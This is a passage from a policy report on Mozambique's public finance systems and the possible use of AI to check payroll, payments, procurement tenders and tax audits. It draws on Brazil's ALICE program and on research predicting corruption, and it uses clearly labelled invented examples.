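This was a large achievement for a state that had kept its books by hand. Officials who used the system told the 2011 team that it was secure, reliable and easy to use, despite slow connections. But nine years after the first payments, about two-fifths of spending did not go directly from the treasury to the recipient, and roughly 300 offices had not yet joined the system.

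The expected completion date kept moving back. Under the 2004 regulations, municipalities and state companies were to be included by 2007. In 2011 the IMF team thought the roll-out could finish within four years, and in 2014 a later IMF team called the end of 2015 "entirely achievable". Gulé Júnior and colleagues, whose study covers the years to 2021, still describe a system that reaches most state bodies but only some municipalities, and lacks some planned modules. CEDSIF's debt module was to enter the 2013–15 action plan but was still on Tivane's list of unfinished work in 2024.

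Some causes of the delay would matter less this time. Each new office needed computers, a connection and trained staff, and some districts lacked reliable electricity or a bank. Linking two databases in Maputo avoids these problems. The share of wages paid directly more than quadrupled in three years, which shows that a narrow task can go faster. But the IMF blamed early setbacks on slow approval of regulations, the reform unit's limited capacity and the difficulty of loading old budget records, and an AI project would probably face all of these too. The five years of the digital plan should be enough for a clean supplier register and a link between payroll and tax records, but are unlikely to be enough to cover every public body.

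### Preparing the records

Recording the missing transactions comes first, because no later step can make up for them. Pessoa and colleagues advised CEDSIF to start with the offices that handle the most transactions and the most money. The current validation of supplier debts is another chance to collect data. If inspectors record a tax number, a bank account and a delivery date for each claim instead of only listing totals, the ministry will have a usable record of past purchases for little extra effort, and nobody will have to redo the work.

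Every supplier and employee needs a single identifier. Mozambique already has a suitable one, the tax number (NUIT), which the law requires in most financial transactions. By 2014 CEDSIF had built a supplier catalogue with data from the tax authority, and its register of state employees held a tax number and bank details for each person. A temporary register covered provisional staff so that two payroll systems could not both pay the same employee, but the security services were still not included. The finance ministry does not need to wait for the planned national digital identity, which would also cover businesses. The government sought consultants for that project in May 2026, according to Lusa.

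With shared identifiers, CEDSIF can link the tax, payroll, procurement and treasury records. A link may be as simple as an automatic check in the tax system, before e-SISTAFE makes a payment, that the supplier's number exists and belongs to that name. A link to the payroll could show whether a supplier shares a bank account with the official who approved the contract. e-SISTAFE's modules have been able to share services since about 2013, so the obstacle is more likely to be agreeing who may see whose data than the technology.

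Old entries need correcting too, and van Eden and colleagues called errors in data entry and coding a "major concern". Correcting all 20 years of records would be a waste. The last three years and the largest suppliers matter most for a payment check, while a forecast needs a longer series, but only of totals. If nobody can establish the correct entry, clerks should mark it as unreliable instead of guessing, because a program will treat a guess as fact.

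The log of changes has to be running before the corrections start. It should record who changed an entry, when, and the previous value, and no administrator should be able to delete it. If someone changes a supplier's bank account number before a payment and restores it afterwards, the supplier file will look normal and only the log will show what happened. Pessoa and colleagues called for such audit trails in 2011. They also found that the audit court still wanted handwritten accounting books alongside the electronic records, because the rules seemed to require them, so the legal standing of an electronic log may need checking.

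This order isn't rigid. A language model could help with the preparation, for example by suggesting which names belong together, though it can't replace invoices that nobody kept.

### One supplier under three names

A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. A carpentry firm delivers 1,800 school desks for 5.4 million meticais, and the district pays the invoice. The provincial education office, which works from a cash advance, receives a copy and pays it again. A neighbouring district buys some benches from the same firm.

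| Payment | Where recorded | Supplier as written | Tax number ends in | Invoice | Meticais |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e-SISTAFE | Carpintaria Mucavele, Lda | 456 | 58 | 5,400,000 |
| B | Provincial office's own ledger | Carp. Mucavele Limitada | (blank) | 58 | 5,400,000 |
| C | e-SISTAFE | Carpintaria Mukavele | 465 | 61 | 900,000 |

All three payments went to the same bank account. The duplicate check flags two payments if their supplier, invoice number and amount all match.

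With only the data in e-SISTAFE, the check compares payments A and C and finds no match, because B is not recorded there. Once the provincial office enters its spending, the check can compare all three payments, but it still finds no match because it treats "Carpintaria Mucavele, Lda" and "Carp. Mucavele Limitada" as different suppliers. Dropping the name from the rule would catch this pair, but it would also flag unrelated firms that use the same invoice number and charge the same round sum.

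To link the records, a program first removes "Lda" and "Limitada", both meaning a limited company, and writes "Carp." in full. A and B now have the same name, and C differs by one letter. The names alone don't prove that the records belong to one firm, because Mucavele and Mukavele could be cousins with separate workshops. The shared bank account makes a single firm much more likely, and an official confirms it in the tax register, fills in the missing number and corrects the two swapped digits. The check then flags A and B, worth 5.4 million meticais each, and correctly does not flag C.

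A person still has to check the flag. If the bank rejected the first transfer and the province paid instead, the flag is a false positive. If both transfers arrived, the state can reclaim 5.4 million meticais or deduct that amount from other bills it owes the firm.

The supplier catalogue should prevent some of these errors in new direct payments, so the problem is likelier in old records, tender files and spending from advances. It could still be a large job. The repayment plan covers 45,617 suppliers, which makes

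45,617 × 45,616 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.04 billion

possible pairs. A computer can compare them all, but if just one pair in 100,000 looks alike, people have to settle about 10,400 cases. At 50 cases a day, that is roughly 208 working days for one clerk. The plan's own count of suppliers may include some firms twice.

### Who would do the work and pay for it

CEDSIF, which the government created in 2010, could link the records, but the Ministry of Finance has to decide what the links are for. Van Eden and colleagues counted 46 activities in the then-current reform plan and found that at least 25 were mainly about information technology, while officials used only part of what CEDSIF had already built. They recommended a steering committee under the minister and a coordination unit beside CEDSIF. The same division makes sense for AI. CEDSIF can write the duplicate check, but the treasury must decide whether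 a flag stops the payment and who responds when the supplier calls.

The digital transformation agency complicates this. It is part of the wider programme that President Daniel Chapo launched at a national conference, which UNDP (2026) dates to 11–12 February. According to Zawya, Chapo told the conference that "there must be no technological islands within the state." A commission was to list the existing systems, remove duplicates and draft a roadmap by the middle of the year. allAfrica reported that in September the commission still needed two to three months to finish its operational plan and publish the costs.

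That programme includes a portal to connect state databases, a government cloud and a single data centre. If CEDSIF builds its own link to the tax system while the agency builds a portal for the same purpose, the state will have to pay for and maintain both. CEDSIF and the agency have at least some contact, since an ITU concept note proposes CEDSIF's chairman as a speaker at the launch of work on the national digital strategy. The ministry and the agency should agree in writing which connection will carry supplier data before either buys anything.

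Much less money is available now than in the e-SISTAFE years. Donors provided US$157 million for public finance reform from 2010 to 2014, or about US$31 million a year. The IMF project that Switzerland finances has US$3.1 million in total. According to Palacio, it began in 2020 and has paid for a resident adviser, a coordinator and several short expert visits. For digital transformation, it provided a diagnosis to support the information technology plan (PDTI). Such advice can prevent expensive mistakes, but servers and clerks to correct records must be funded separately. Pessoa and colleagues had already urged CEDSIF in 2011 to draw up a plan with the same initials, so the ministry's greatest need is unlikely to be more diagnosis.

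CEDSIF has also been responsible for equipping and training each office that joins e-SISTAFE, so every new district adds to its costs. The proposed World Bank grant, mostly for staffing and pay, could only partly help with these costs.

### Training officials

On 29 October 2026 the governments of Mozambique and the United States, with Google, held a one-day course for public officials. Portal do Governo de Moçambique's *Moçambique recebe formação em inteligência artificial e computação em nuvem* lists four topics: opportunities for AI in Africa, cloud infrastructure, data and AI policy, and uses in public services. Joylynn Kirui, an AI specialist from the training company UpSkill Universe, led case studies, debates and practical exercises, some of them on privacy and safe use. Officials came from the ministries of justice, agriculture and public works, among others, but the announcement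 does not name the finance ministry.

A day of training can show officials what the technology can do and perhaps help them ask vendors better questions, but it cannot teach an accountant to test a check for duplicates. More than 4,000 officials had received e-SISTAFE training by 2011, and the IMF team still found that many did not understand why the date of an entry mattered. Because Google sells cloud services, the finance ministry should not rely only on Google's courses when deciding whether to buy one of those services.

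Training should focus on specific tasks. Clerks need to practise entering contracts on the day they are signed, auditors need to learn to query the log, and a few people at CEDSIF need to learn to measure how often a tool is wrong. Managers need training too. Gulé Júnior and colleagues criticise managers' weak commitment and decisions that ignore the information already in e-SISTAFE.

### Building in-house or buying a service

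Communications minister Américo Muchanga wants private companies to build state systems under contract while the state sets the architecture and rules, according to Lusa. CEDSIF has mostly built state systems itself, and it still develops software. In April 2025, Chapo saw a platform CEDSIF had built for the finance ministry's asset management office, according to the state news agency AIM.

| | CEDSIF builds and runs the tool | The ministry buys a service |
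|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, then salaries, servers and repairs | Low at the start, then a regular fee, probably in foreign currency |
| Skills | Developers and data specialists, whom private firms also want | Fewer developers, but people who can write the contract and test the results |
| Data location | State servers in Mozambique | Set by the contract, possibly abroad |
| Dependence | A small group of employees who may leave | One company's prices, file formats and continued interest |

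Mozambique has tried both buying software and building its own. For taxes, it chose to adapt an Oracle product, which was due to start operating in 2014 and was already badly late when van Eden and colleagues visited that year. CEDSIF's own payroll software was spreading quickly at the time, and the visitors advised finishing it instead of spending large sums on Oracle's personnel system. A tax system is harder to set up than a payroll system, so these two cases don't show which approach is better. But the state still had to define its own procedures when it bought a product. Building in-house doesn't remove dependence on suppliers either, since CEDSIF's 2011 plans for its data centre relied on Oracle's combined database hardware and software.

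The state's poor payment record is an argument against renting software. An unpaid software company can switch off its service the same day, more easily than a carpenter could take back desks. If payment checks depend on rented software, the ministry has to protect the money for the fee as firmly as it protects salaries.

The central bank's *Aviso 6/GBM/2026* (Banco de Moçambique, 2026) requires financial institutions that want to use an outside data centre to submit the draft contract, a classification of the data, a recovery plan and the names of subcontractors. The institutions must also assess the risk of relying too heavily on one provider. The finance ministry could apply the same requirements to itself when deciding where to store its data, because national payroll and tax records are at least as sensitive as a bank's records.

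CEDSIF should build the tools for duplicate checks and supplier matching itself, because they are fairly simple, use sensitive records and need frequent adjustment to local habits. It would make no sense for CEDSIF to train its own large language model. For reading scanned contracts, the ministry could rent a model or run a freely downloadable one on state servers. The second option keeps the documents in the country but requires expensive hardware and staff to maintain it. If the ministry rents, the rental contract should give the state its data, its corrections and the history of flags in a format that another company can use. CEDSIF should test that export in the first year, while the ministry can still afford to change suppliers.

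## Using AI to check payroll, payments and contracts

A state that links its records can look for salaries it should not pay, invoices that need a second look and tenders that may be rigged. Payroll is the easiest to check and needs the least AI. Finding unusual payments and suspicious contracts takes some statistics and much more human judgement.

### Payroll

It is unknown whether the strategy or the digital plan provides for payroll matching, but the government has announced payroll checks elsewhere. In the fiscal framework, it promises audits and proof-of-life checks, and in October 2026 the cabinet approved a regulation on compulsory retirement. According to Portal do Governo de Moçambique, the regulation includes a mechanism to automatically remove employees who reach the age limit.

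CEDSIF built most of the necessary registers more than ten years ago. The IMF report by van Eden and colleagues lists e-CAF for permanent staff, e-CPAE for provisional staff and e-CAP for pensioners as of the end of 2013. A fourth system, e-Folha, pays only employees registered in e-CAF under a single tax number, so it cannot easily pay the same person twice. By the end of 2013, about 75% of the 260,000 registered employees received their salaries directly in their bank accounts. The share of wages paid this way over 2013 as a whole was much lower, at 38.5%, probably because many employees switched during the year and the security services were not included.

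To find duplicates, a program sorts one month's salary files by tax number and lists every number that occurs twice. It then sorts the files by bank account, which catches a person who has two tax numbers but collects both salaries in the same account. For the other cases, it compares the salary files with a second register.

| Case | Records to compare | Is simple matching enough? | Possible innocent explanation |
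|---|---|---|---|
| Two salaries for one person | Salary files from all payroll systems | Yes | The person has two approved part-time posts |
| A salary and a pension | e-Folha and e-CAP | Yes | The state rehired a retired doctor |
| A dead employee or pensioner | Salary and pension files, civil register of deaths | Only if somebody registered the death | A clerk typed the wrong person's number |
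| An employee past the age limit | Dates of birth in e-CAF | Yes | The state extended the employment |
| An employee who never comes to work | Attendance sheets, visits to the workplace | No | The employee is on sick leave or has moved to another school |

A simple database query is enough for the matches marked "yes", so none of them requires AI. AI might help detect teacher absence, for example by reading scanned attendance sheets or ranking schools for inspection visits. But a head teacher who covers for an absent colleague will mark that colleague present, and then only a visit will reveal the absence.

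The human resources office of the employing ministry should confirm a match before the treasury stops a salary. If that office created the false employee, it will confirm that he exists, so the General Inspectorate of Finance should check a sample itself. The tests in the table will still miss the most careful fraud, in which the false employee has a real tax number, a separate bank account and a plausible date of birth.

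Even a simple rule, such as removing employees from the payroll at retirement age, needs exceptions. Portal do Governo de Moçambique reports that the state can extend an employee's service on its own initiative. The institution has to justify the extension, and a medical board has to confirm that the employee is fit. A program that checks only dates of birth would stop paying a surgeon whose papers are still with the medical board. It would be safer to send the institution a list of employees several months before they reach retirement age and remove only those for whom it has not started an extension.

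The government first counted about 19,000 employees due for retirement and now thinks there may be more. The first figure is almost the same as the one it gave in 2025 for employees who did not exist, but the two groups are different. Removing someone who has reached the age limit doesn't uncover a fraud, and it may save less than expected because a retired employee normally draws a pension.

The larger weakness is coverage. When van Eden and colleagues visited for the IMF, the police and the armed forces ran their own payrolls and received the money for them as monthly advances. Pensions were further behind, with the treasury directly paying only about 2% of civil pensions at central level and 0.1% of military ones in 2013. The team therefore considered a pension register and payment module more urgent than a sophisticated personnel system. If the police and military payrolls are still separate,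 bringing them into e-Folha would probably uncover more improper payments than applying any AI model to the civilian staff already in it.

Matching also wrongly flags real employees when a register is incomplete. In 2014 some employees were left out of direct payment because the audit court had not yet approved their appointments. A program would list them as receiving a salary without being on the register, just as it would list false employees.

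### Payments

It is also unknown whether the strategy or the digital plan mentions anomaly detection for invoices. The closest announced aim, in the digital plan, is to make processes more automated and integrated, which a few fixed rules could achieve without AI.

A program uses the payment records in e-SISTAFE, the supplier register, and the contract and receipt for each purchase. It first groups payments that should be similar, such as one hospital's purchases of diesel. It then calculates what is usual for each group and scores each payment by how far it differs. The following payments are invented.

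| Payment | Invoice date | Payment date | Supplier | Amount (thousand meticais) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 February | 16 March | A | 210 |
| 2 | 10 March | 14 April | A | 195 |
| 3 | 9 April | 15 May | A | 220 |
| 4 | 11 May | 12 June | A | 205 |
| 5 | 10 June | 15 July | A | 200 |
| 6 | 29 June | 30 June | B | 640 |
| 7 | 10 July | 14 August | A | 215 |

Anyone can see that payment 6 is odd, but the usual statistical test misses it. The seven amounts have an average of 269 and a standard deviation of 164, so payment 6 lies

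(640 − 269) ÷ 164 = 2.3

standard deviations above the average, short of the common limit of 3. The large payment has raised both the average and the spread against which the program measures it. In a group of *n* payments, no score can exceed (*n* − 1) ÷ √*n*, which is 2.27 for seven. A group needs at least 11 payments before any of them can pass 3. An office that buys diesel once a month would need almost a year of records for the test to work at all. Comparing each new payment only with earlier ones avoids the problem, but a first sweep through old data has no clean history to start from.

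The median, the middle value when the amounts are in order, is much harder to distort. Here it is 210, and the median distance from it is 10. Payment 6 now scores

(640 − 210) ÷ 10 = 43,

while the next highest score is 1.5.

Machine learning becomes useful when the oddity lies in a combination of features. One common method, the isolation forest, cuts the data at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each payment from the rest. If the first cut falls at random between the lowest amount, 195, and the highest, 640, it separates payment 6 with a probability of

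(640 − 220) ÷ (640 − 195) = 94%.

Payment 1, in the middle of the group, needs at least two cuts. The program repeats this hundreds of times, also cutting by the date, the supplier's age and the number of days between invoice and payment. Supplier A was paid 32 to 36 days after invoicing and supplier B after one day. A payment of an ordinary amount to a new supplier one day after the invoice could therefore still get a high score.

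The finance officer who certifies invoices should see the flag before the treasury pays, and ask for the delivery note and the reason for the change of supplier. The reason may be innocent. For example, supplier A may have run out of diesel while the hospital was running its generators through a long power cut. But the officer should not be able to close the case alone. Internal control officers answer to the managers whose payments they check, so van Eden and colleagues proposed that the officers also report to the General Inspectorate of Finance or become finance ministry officials. Sending the inspectorate a copy of each serious flag would have some of the same effect without changing the officers' status.

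The treasury's rules can cause false alarms. In 2014 it released payment authority week by week and withdrew whatever an office had not used within one to two weeks. The budget directorate also held back 10% of non-wage spending until a review in September. Under such rules, an honest office pays several bills in a hurry and spends heavily late in the year. If the rules still work this way, an AI program should compare each district with other districts in the same week, or it will flag many districts whenever the treasury releases money.

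None of these methods can find a debt that nobody recorded. Suppose supplier A delivers another 205,000 meticais of diesel in August and the hospital has no money to pay. If nobody enters the order, the table still has seven rows and every score stays the same. The methods also miss a purchase within the budget at first if offices record it only after the treasury releases the cash, as in 2014.

A different program could look for payments that should exist but don't. The hospital received an invoice each month from February to July, so by September someone should telephone about the missing August invoice. This could work for electricity, rent, fuel or hospital food, but not for the school desks, because a district that buys desks once in ten years has no regular pattern of purchases to show that a record is missing.

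### Contracts

The strategy includes a State Procurement Agency, but it is unknown whether the strategy or the digital plan also mentions automatic risk flags. The cabinet announced procurement controls in October 2026. Portal do Governo de Moçambique describes central purchasing and an electronic platform where suppliers can find tenders and follow them through to the result. The government hopes these measures will reduce irregularities, including firms bidding to supply goods outside their usual business.

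The platform would also provide much of the data for risk flags, which are signs that a tender deserves attention before the state awards the contract.

| Flag | What the program does | Possible innocent explanation | Related October control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Counts valid bids, by buyer and type of goods | Only one firm in the province sells the item | Open access to tenders on the platform |
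| Split purchase | Adds up one office's similar purchases within a set period | Several schools ordered separately | Central purchasing |
| Linked companies | Compares the owners, addresses, telephone numbers and bank accounts of bidders | Two firms use their accountant's address | A platform that records each stage of the tender |
| Firm outside its field | Compares the goods with the firm's registered activity | The firm has expanded | Central purchasing, which the government expects to reduce such bids |

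Suppose an office may buy without an open tender if the price is below 1 million meticais (an invented limit). It needs benches worth 2.7 million and splits the purchase into three lots of 900,000, bought on 3, 8 and 12 June. Each lot is below the limit, but a rule that adds up the office's spending on furniture over any 30 days flags all three because their total is above it.

The rule has to add up purchases by office and type of goods, because a total for each supplier would miss an official who splits a purchase among three companies. The check for linked companies can also find this if the companies have the same owner, unless the owner has registered them in other people's names, such as a cousin's and a driver's.

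Central purchasing will change which flags matter. A national agency that orders 50,000 desks at once has little reason to split the order, but few carpenters can bid for it. Single bids could therefore become more common for legitimate reasons, and they could also cost the state more. The government expects larger purchases to improve its bargaining position, and they may well do so as long as several firms are big enough to compete.

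Collusion between separate firms is harder to detect. *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice* (Dantas and Martins, 2022), a student paper from the Catholic University of Brasília, describes a program at Cade, Brazil's competition authority. The program tests for firms that take turns winning, hold back bids or submit bids meant to lose. It also compares the wording of bids and the metadata in their files. A 2018 operation that used the program found suspicious behaviour by 13 firms, evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs of coordination in more than 4,700. Such tests need the losing bids as well as the winning one, so Mozambique's platform should store all bids from the first day.

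The state may be able to check bids against a catalogue of goods with reference prices, which CEDSIF had created by the end of 2013, according to van Eden and colleagues. If those prices are up to date, a program can flag a bid that is far above the reference price for the same item. With outdated prices, it would also flag honest suppliers when market prices rise, for example for timber.

A procurement officer should receive the flags before the award, when it is still easy to correct the documents or invite more bids. The agency running the tender should not be the only body to see them, because it would be judging its own work. In 2013 the audit court already had to approve certain contracts in advance, but it asked only which budget line covered the spending, not for proof that the office had reserved the money. Attaching the flags and proof of the reservation to the same file would give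 the court better grounds for its decision without creating another procedure.

### What other governments have measured

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a broad survey of AI in government. One chapter, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions of government*, says experts analysed 200 uses of AI in fields including public financial management, procurement and anti-corruption work. Such a collection of cases shows what governments are trying, but not how often it works. *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, a summary by the Catalan public body AOC, notes that most governments still have no comprehensive process for measuring the results of AI.

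The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* names skills shortages, outdated systems, poor data governance and fragmented investment as obstacles. Mozambique has all of these to some degree, so the OECD's successful cases would apply there only where the country had first dealt with them. Brazil is a better source of figures because it has used software to screen tenders for about a decade, and researchers there have had unusually good audit data.

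### Brazil's ALICE and the screening of tenders

ALICE is a program that scans Brazil's public tenders and flags suspicious ones for auditors. It belongs to the CGU, the federal comptroller's office, which has about 1,157 audit staff and faces roughly 500 tender notices a day. *ALICE*, a paper by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes how the program works. They are CGU auditors and present it favorably.

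Every morning the program collects new tenders from the government's purchasing websites and runs 37 automated tests on them. Some search the text for suspect wording, such as a specification so detailed that only one supplier can meet it. Others compare suppliers with 46 government databases, including the list of firms barred from public contracts. Another uses statistics and AI to estimate a normal price range from past purchases. The program e-mails its findings to more than 900 users. It also opens an audit task for the most serious alerts, which an auditor must confirm or reject. Most of this is rule-based automation and record matching. Tests for collusion were still being planned when Borges and colleagues wrote.

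Dantas and Martins quote CGU figures for the 2019 and 2020 results. The regional newspaper Jornal Panorama Minas reports the 2024 results, and CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* has the latest.

| Year | Work reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Preventive action on 41 tenders worth about R$4.2 billion | 9 cancelled, 15 suspended, 11 adjusted |
| 2020 | 1,276 alerts, leading to 77 audits of tenders worth R$2.69 billion | Tenders worth R$718 million suspended or cancelled |
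| 2024 | 118,069 purchases screened and 206 audits begun, covering R$25.57 billion | R$257 million saved in completed audits |
| 2025 | Integration of ALICE into the federal purchasing system | Contribution to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion |

These results are impressive, but they do not isolate the effect of the software because nobody ran the same audits without ALICE. Experienced auditors would have noticed some of the largest tenders anyway. Suspending a tender also does not necessarily save money, because the purchase may resume a month later at the same price. The 2024 saving is the easiest to interpret, at about 1% of the value under audit. The 2025 total is nearly twelve times as large and comes from only 70 cases, so either a few huge contracts account for most of it or the CGU counted benefits differently.

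Borges and colleagues also report that an audit based on an alert can take as little as eight days, while a conventional one takes an average of 400. These figures compare a best case with an average, and checking one tender is a much smaller job than auditing a whole programme. Speed still matters, because an auditor who finds an unfair clause before bids close can have it removed.

The main evidence on false alarms is thin. Dantas and Martins examined the 17 alerts that ALICE raised in 2021 about three state technology and telecommunications companies, and found that 13 of them, or 76%, were unfounded. They chose those companies because the data were easy to get. Even if the 17 alerts had been a random sample, the true share of unfounded alerts could be between about 50% and 93%. Dantas and Martins still concluded that the financial benefits exceeded the cost of the auditors' time. The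 CGU has since switched off its weakest tests. Borges and colleagues say that this reduced false alarms and raised users' trust, but they don't give a new rate.

Auditors can also disagree about a clear alert. Muniz, Montenegro and colleagues found in *Inovações na análise de preços do sistema ALICE* that regional offices, and even members of the same team, used different methods to determine market prices because there was no standard one. If inspectors in Beira and Nampula use different market prices for the same desk, better software won't settle whether the supplier overcharged.

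To get similar results, Mozambique would need buyers to publish tender documents as searchable text before bids close, which the new platform could ensure. The state would also need usable lists of barred firms and company owners. Tenders in both countries are in Portuguese, so Mozambique could adapt many of the text searches, although the legal terms and requirements differ.

Having enough staff is the harder condition to meet. ALICE produces work for more than a thousand auditors, whereas Mozambique's audit court completed 52 audits in all of 2024. A lighter procedure might help. According to its *Relatório Final ALICE*, Brazil's defence ministry now responds to alerts by advising the purchasing office instead of starting a formal assessment. This takes less time, but a purchasing office can ignore advice, so Mozambique would have to require a written reply before the contract is awarded.

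Brazil's ALICE also took years to develop. The CGU conceived it in 2014, suspended it for a time in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems, and released a much more capable version in 2020. On that schedule, a Mozambican tool started in 2027 would mature a few years after the digital plan ends.

### Predicting corruption from municipal budgets

A government can also use its accounts to decide where to send auditors. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. In a simulation, audits guided by its predictions found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random audits.

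Brazil had exceptionally good data for this. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each. In the 2021 version of their study, Ash and colleagues used the audit results for 1,481 municipalities and 797 items from each municipality's annual accounts. They counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors found severe irregularities such as fraud, illegal procurement or over-invoicing. Auditors found such irregularities in 42% of first audits.

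The program builds dozens of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the budget, and adds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. It was right in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for always guessing "not corrupt". According to the online appendix by Ash and colleagues, 1,248 of the 1,734 cases that the program flagged as corrupt were corrupt, a precision of 72%, and it missed 993 of the 2,241 corrupt cases.

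The actual audits, about 203 a year, uncovered about 95 corrupt municipalities. When the researchers simulated auditing the same number of municipalities with the highest predicted risk, 86% were corrupt, or about 174 of 203. The share fell only to 84% when they audited each political party's municipalities at the same rate. Mozambique should copy this precaution, because a program that sent auditors mainly to opposition strongholds would quickly lose public trust, however accurate it was.

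In the main test, the program could learn from one year of a municipality's accounts and then predict another year for the same place, so its predictions may have relied partly on recognising the municipality. The researchers therefore also tested it on municipalities left out of the training data, which is more relevant to Mozambique. The program's chance of ranking a corrupt municipality above a clean one fell from 78% to 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The simulation used the version that scored 78%, so the gain from sending auditors to places they had never visited would probably be well below double.

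Auditors also can't tell from the prediction why a district has a high score. None of the most important budget items consistently raised or lowered the predicted risk, because the effect of each depended on the others. An inspector sent to the district would not know which invoices to check first, whereas an ALICE alert at least points to a clause or a company.

To reproduce the Brazilian result, Mozambique would need comparable accounts from many local bodies and honest, representative audit findings. It had fewer than 1,000 budget units at the end of 2013, compared with 5,563 municipalities in Brazil. At 52 audits a year, the number done in 2024, it would take 28 years to collect as many audit results as the Brazilian study used. All 52 were in the south, so the predictions of a program trained on them would be guesses for Cabo Delgado or Tete. Studies of other countries have met similar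 problems. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a study of Ecuador, attributes the limited use of machine learning against corruption to the scarcity of large, reliable sets of labelled cases. In Colombia, *Predicting Politicians' Misconduct* relied on disciplinary prosecutions of mayors, which partly reflect whom the inspectors decided to pursue.

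Old audit reports could supply some of the missing examples. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) searches Brazilian municipal audit reports for terms that signal severe irregularities and combines the counts into a single score. The score explained 71–73% of the variation in human readers' judgements where those readers agreed most closely. It explained only about 30% of the variation in the CGU's classification of severe irregularities, so it cannot replace the auditors' conclusions. Machine learning gave almost the same scores as the word list, so an audit court with few programmers could use the simpler method.

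Reading old reports cannot make up for the lack of information on districts that nobody audited. The audit court could begin to fill this gap by choosing some audits by lottery across all provinces, as Brazil did. Even 20 such audits a year would give a first fair picture of how common serious irregularities are in the centre and north. The court could use the findings immediately, though it would need much longer to collect enough of them to train a program.

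## Using AI to select tax audits and forecast revenue and cash

The government's most specific AI plan so far is for the tax authority, and appears in the fiscal framework of June 2025. Tax is also one of the few areas where researchers have compared a computer program's choices with those of officials in a working African administration, and the officials did better.

### The 2025 plan and what has followed

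The framework covers this subject only briefly. According to Lusa, which consulted the document, it includes plans to use AI to strengthen the tax authority's "analytical capacity". It also includes real-time monitoring of high-value transactions and a "segmented and predictive approach to tax control" that uses risk profiles. The authority would therefore sort taxpayers into groups and estimate who has probably underpaid.

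The government expects little extra revenue from these uses of AI. It projects that taxes will rise from 21.3% of GDP in 2026 to 21.5% in 2028. At the 2026 level of GDP, the difference is about 3.3 billion meticais a year, which would come from AI and the framework's other tax measures combined.

Some websites describe a much more detailed plan. VATupdate, a tax news site, lists chatbots and "digital twins", computer models of a real system on which officials can test changes. It credits iAfrica and says it wrote the post partly with AI. The iAfrica article dates the framework's approval to June 2024, a year too early. Another iAfrica article has the right date and a plainer list of measures, close to Lusa's, and 360 Mozambique's *Government Proposes End of Tax Exemptions and Informal Economy Taxation by 2028* refers simply to AI in tax control. Lusa quotes only extracts from the framework,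 and none of them mention chatbots or digital twins. The tools could still appear elsewhere in the document, but for now there is no good reason to treat them as government policy.

The most useful step since then has been a set of new rules for value added tax, which do not involve AI. The rules, which KPMG (2026) summarised in January, require businesses to submit all their invoices to the tax authority. PLMJ's *Reforma Fiscal em Moçambique*, a law firm's guide, also describes a monthly report of all digital transactions. If companies comply, the authority will have a second source of information on what each firm sells. It is unknown whether the invoices arrive in a form software can read, or whether the authority has bought or built any AI tool.

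### How a program chooses whom to audit

For each past audit, the program needs the figures the firm declared, facts about the firm such as its trade and size, and the amount of unpaid tax the inspectors found. It searches these records for patterns that distinguish the firms that had underpaid, then applies the patterns to unaudited returns to give each firm a risk score.

Other records make the score more useful. Suppose e-SISTAFE shows that the state paid a carpentry firm 5.4 million meticais for school desks, while the firm declared sales of 2 million for the whole year. Anomaly detection could miss this, because sales of 2 million may be normal for a carpenter, but comparing the two records reveals the contradiction.

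The authority also has to decide what the score should measure. In this invented example, inspectors have time for two audits.

| Firm | Chance that it underpaid | Likely unpaid tax (million meticais) | Expected amount (million meticais) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Restaurant | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Builder | 50% | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| Fuel importer | 30% | 12.0 | 3.60 |

Inspectors using a list ranked by probability would audit the carpenter and the restaurant, where they can expect to find 0.52 million meticais. They can expect to find 5.6 million at the importer and the builder, which come first when the list is ranked by expected amount. But they would find nothing more often, and small firms might conclude that they will never be audited. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025), a study of Pakistani income tax returns, therefore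 uses a broader score that also counts the cost of the audit and its effect on what the taxpayer pays in later years.

Finally, an inspector goes through the ranked list, removes firms with a recent audit and opens the remaining files. The inspector still has to establish any debt from invoices and accounts, and the taxpayer can appeal. In one Indian state, a program was good at identifying "ghost firms", which exist to sell false invoices, but enforcement did not increase. According to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, the signs the program had learned to recognise were often not violations that officials could act on. The audit teams were also short of staff and time.

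### What past audits leave out

The authority knows the correct tax only for firms it has audited, and inspectors do not choose those firms at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose inspectors audited 100 restaurants after tip-offs from former employees and found that 60 had underpaid. They also audited ten hardware shops, chosen because their files were short, and found that one had underpaid. The database does not record the tip-offs, so a program trained on these audits would estimate that 60% of restaurants and 10% of hardware shops underpay. It would then rank almost every restaurant above every shop.

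Suppose 20% of restaurants and 40% of hardware shops actually underpay. The program wrongly ranks restaurants as the higher risk, and using it makes the error harder to discover. Inspectors follow the list to more restaurants, some of which have underpaid, and hardly ever visit a hardware shop, so next year's training data will be even more one-sided.

Random audits break this circle. If the authority picks 50 restaurants and 50 shops at random, it should find that about 10 restaurants and 20 shops have underpaid. Samples of this size measure each rate only to within about 14 percentage points, but they would nearly always show that underpayment is more common among shops. Inspectors would spend some of their time on honest taxpayers whom neither they nor the program would have picked. Even so, choosing about one audit in ten at random seems reasonable, at least until the authority knows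 how common underpayment is in each trade and province.

### Senegal's experiment with a risk score

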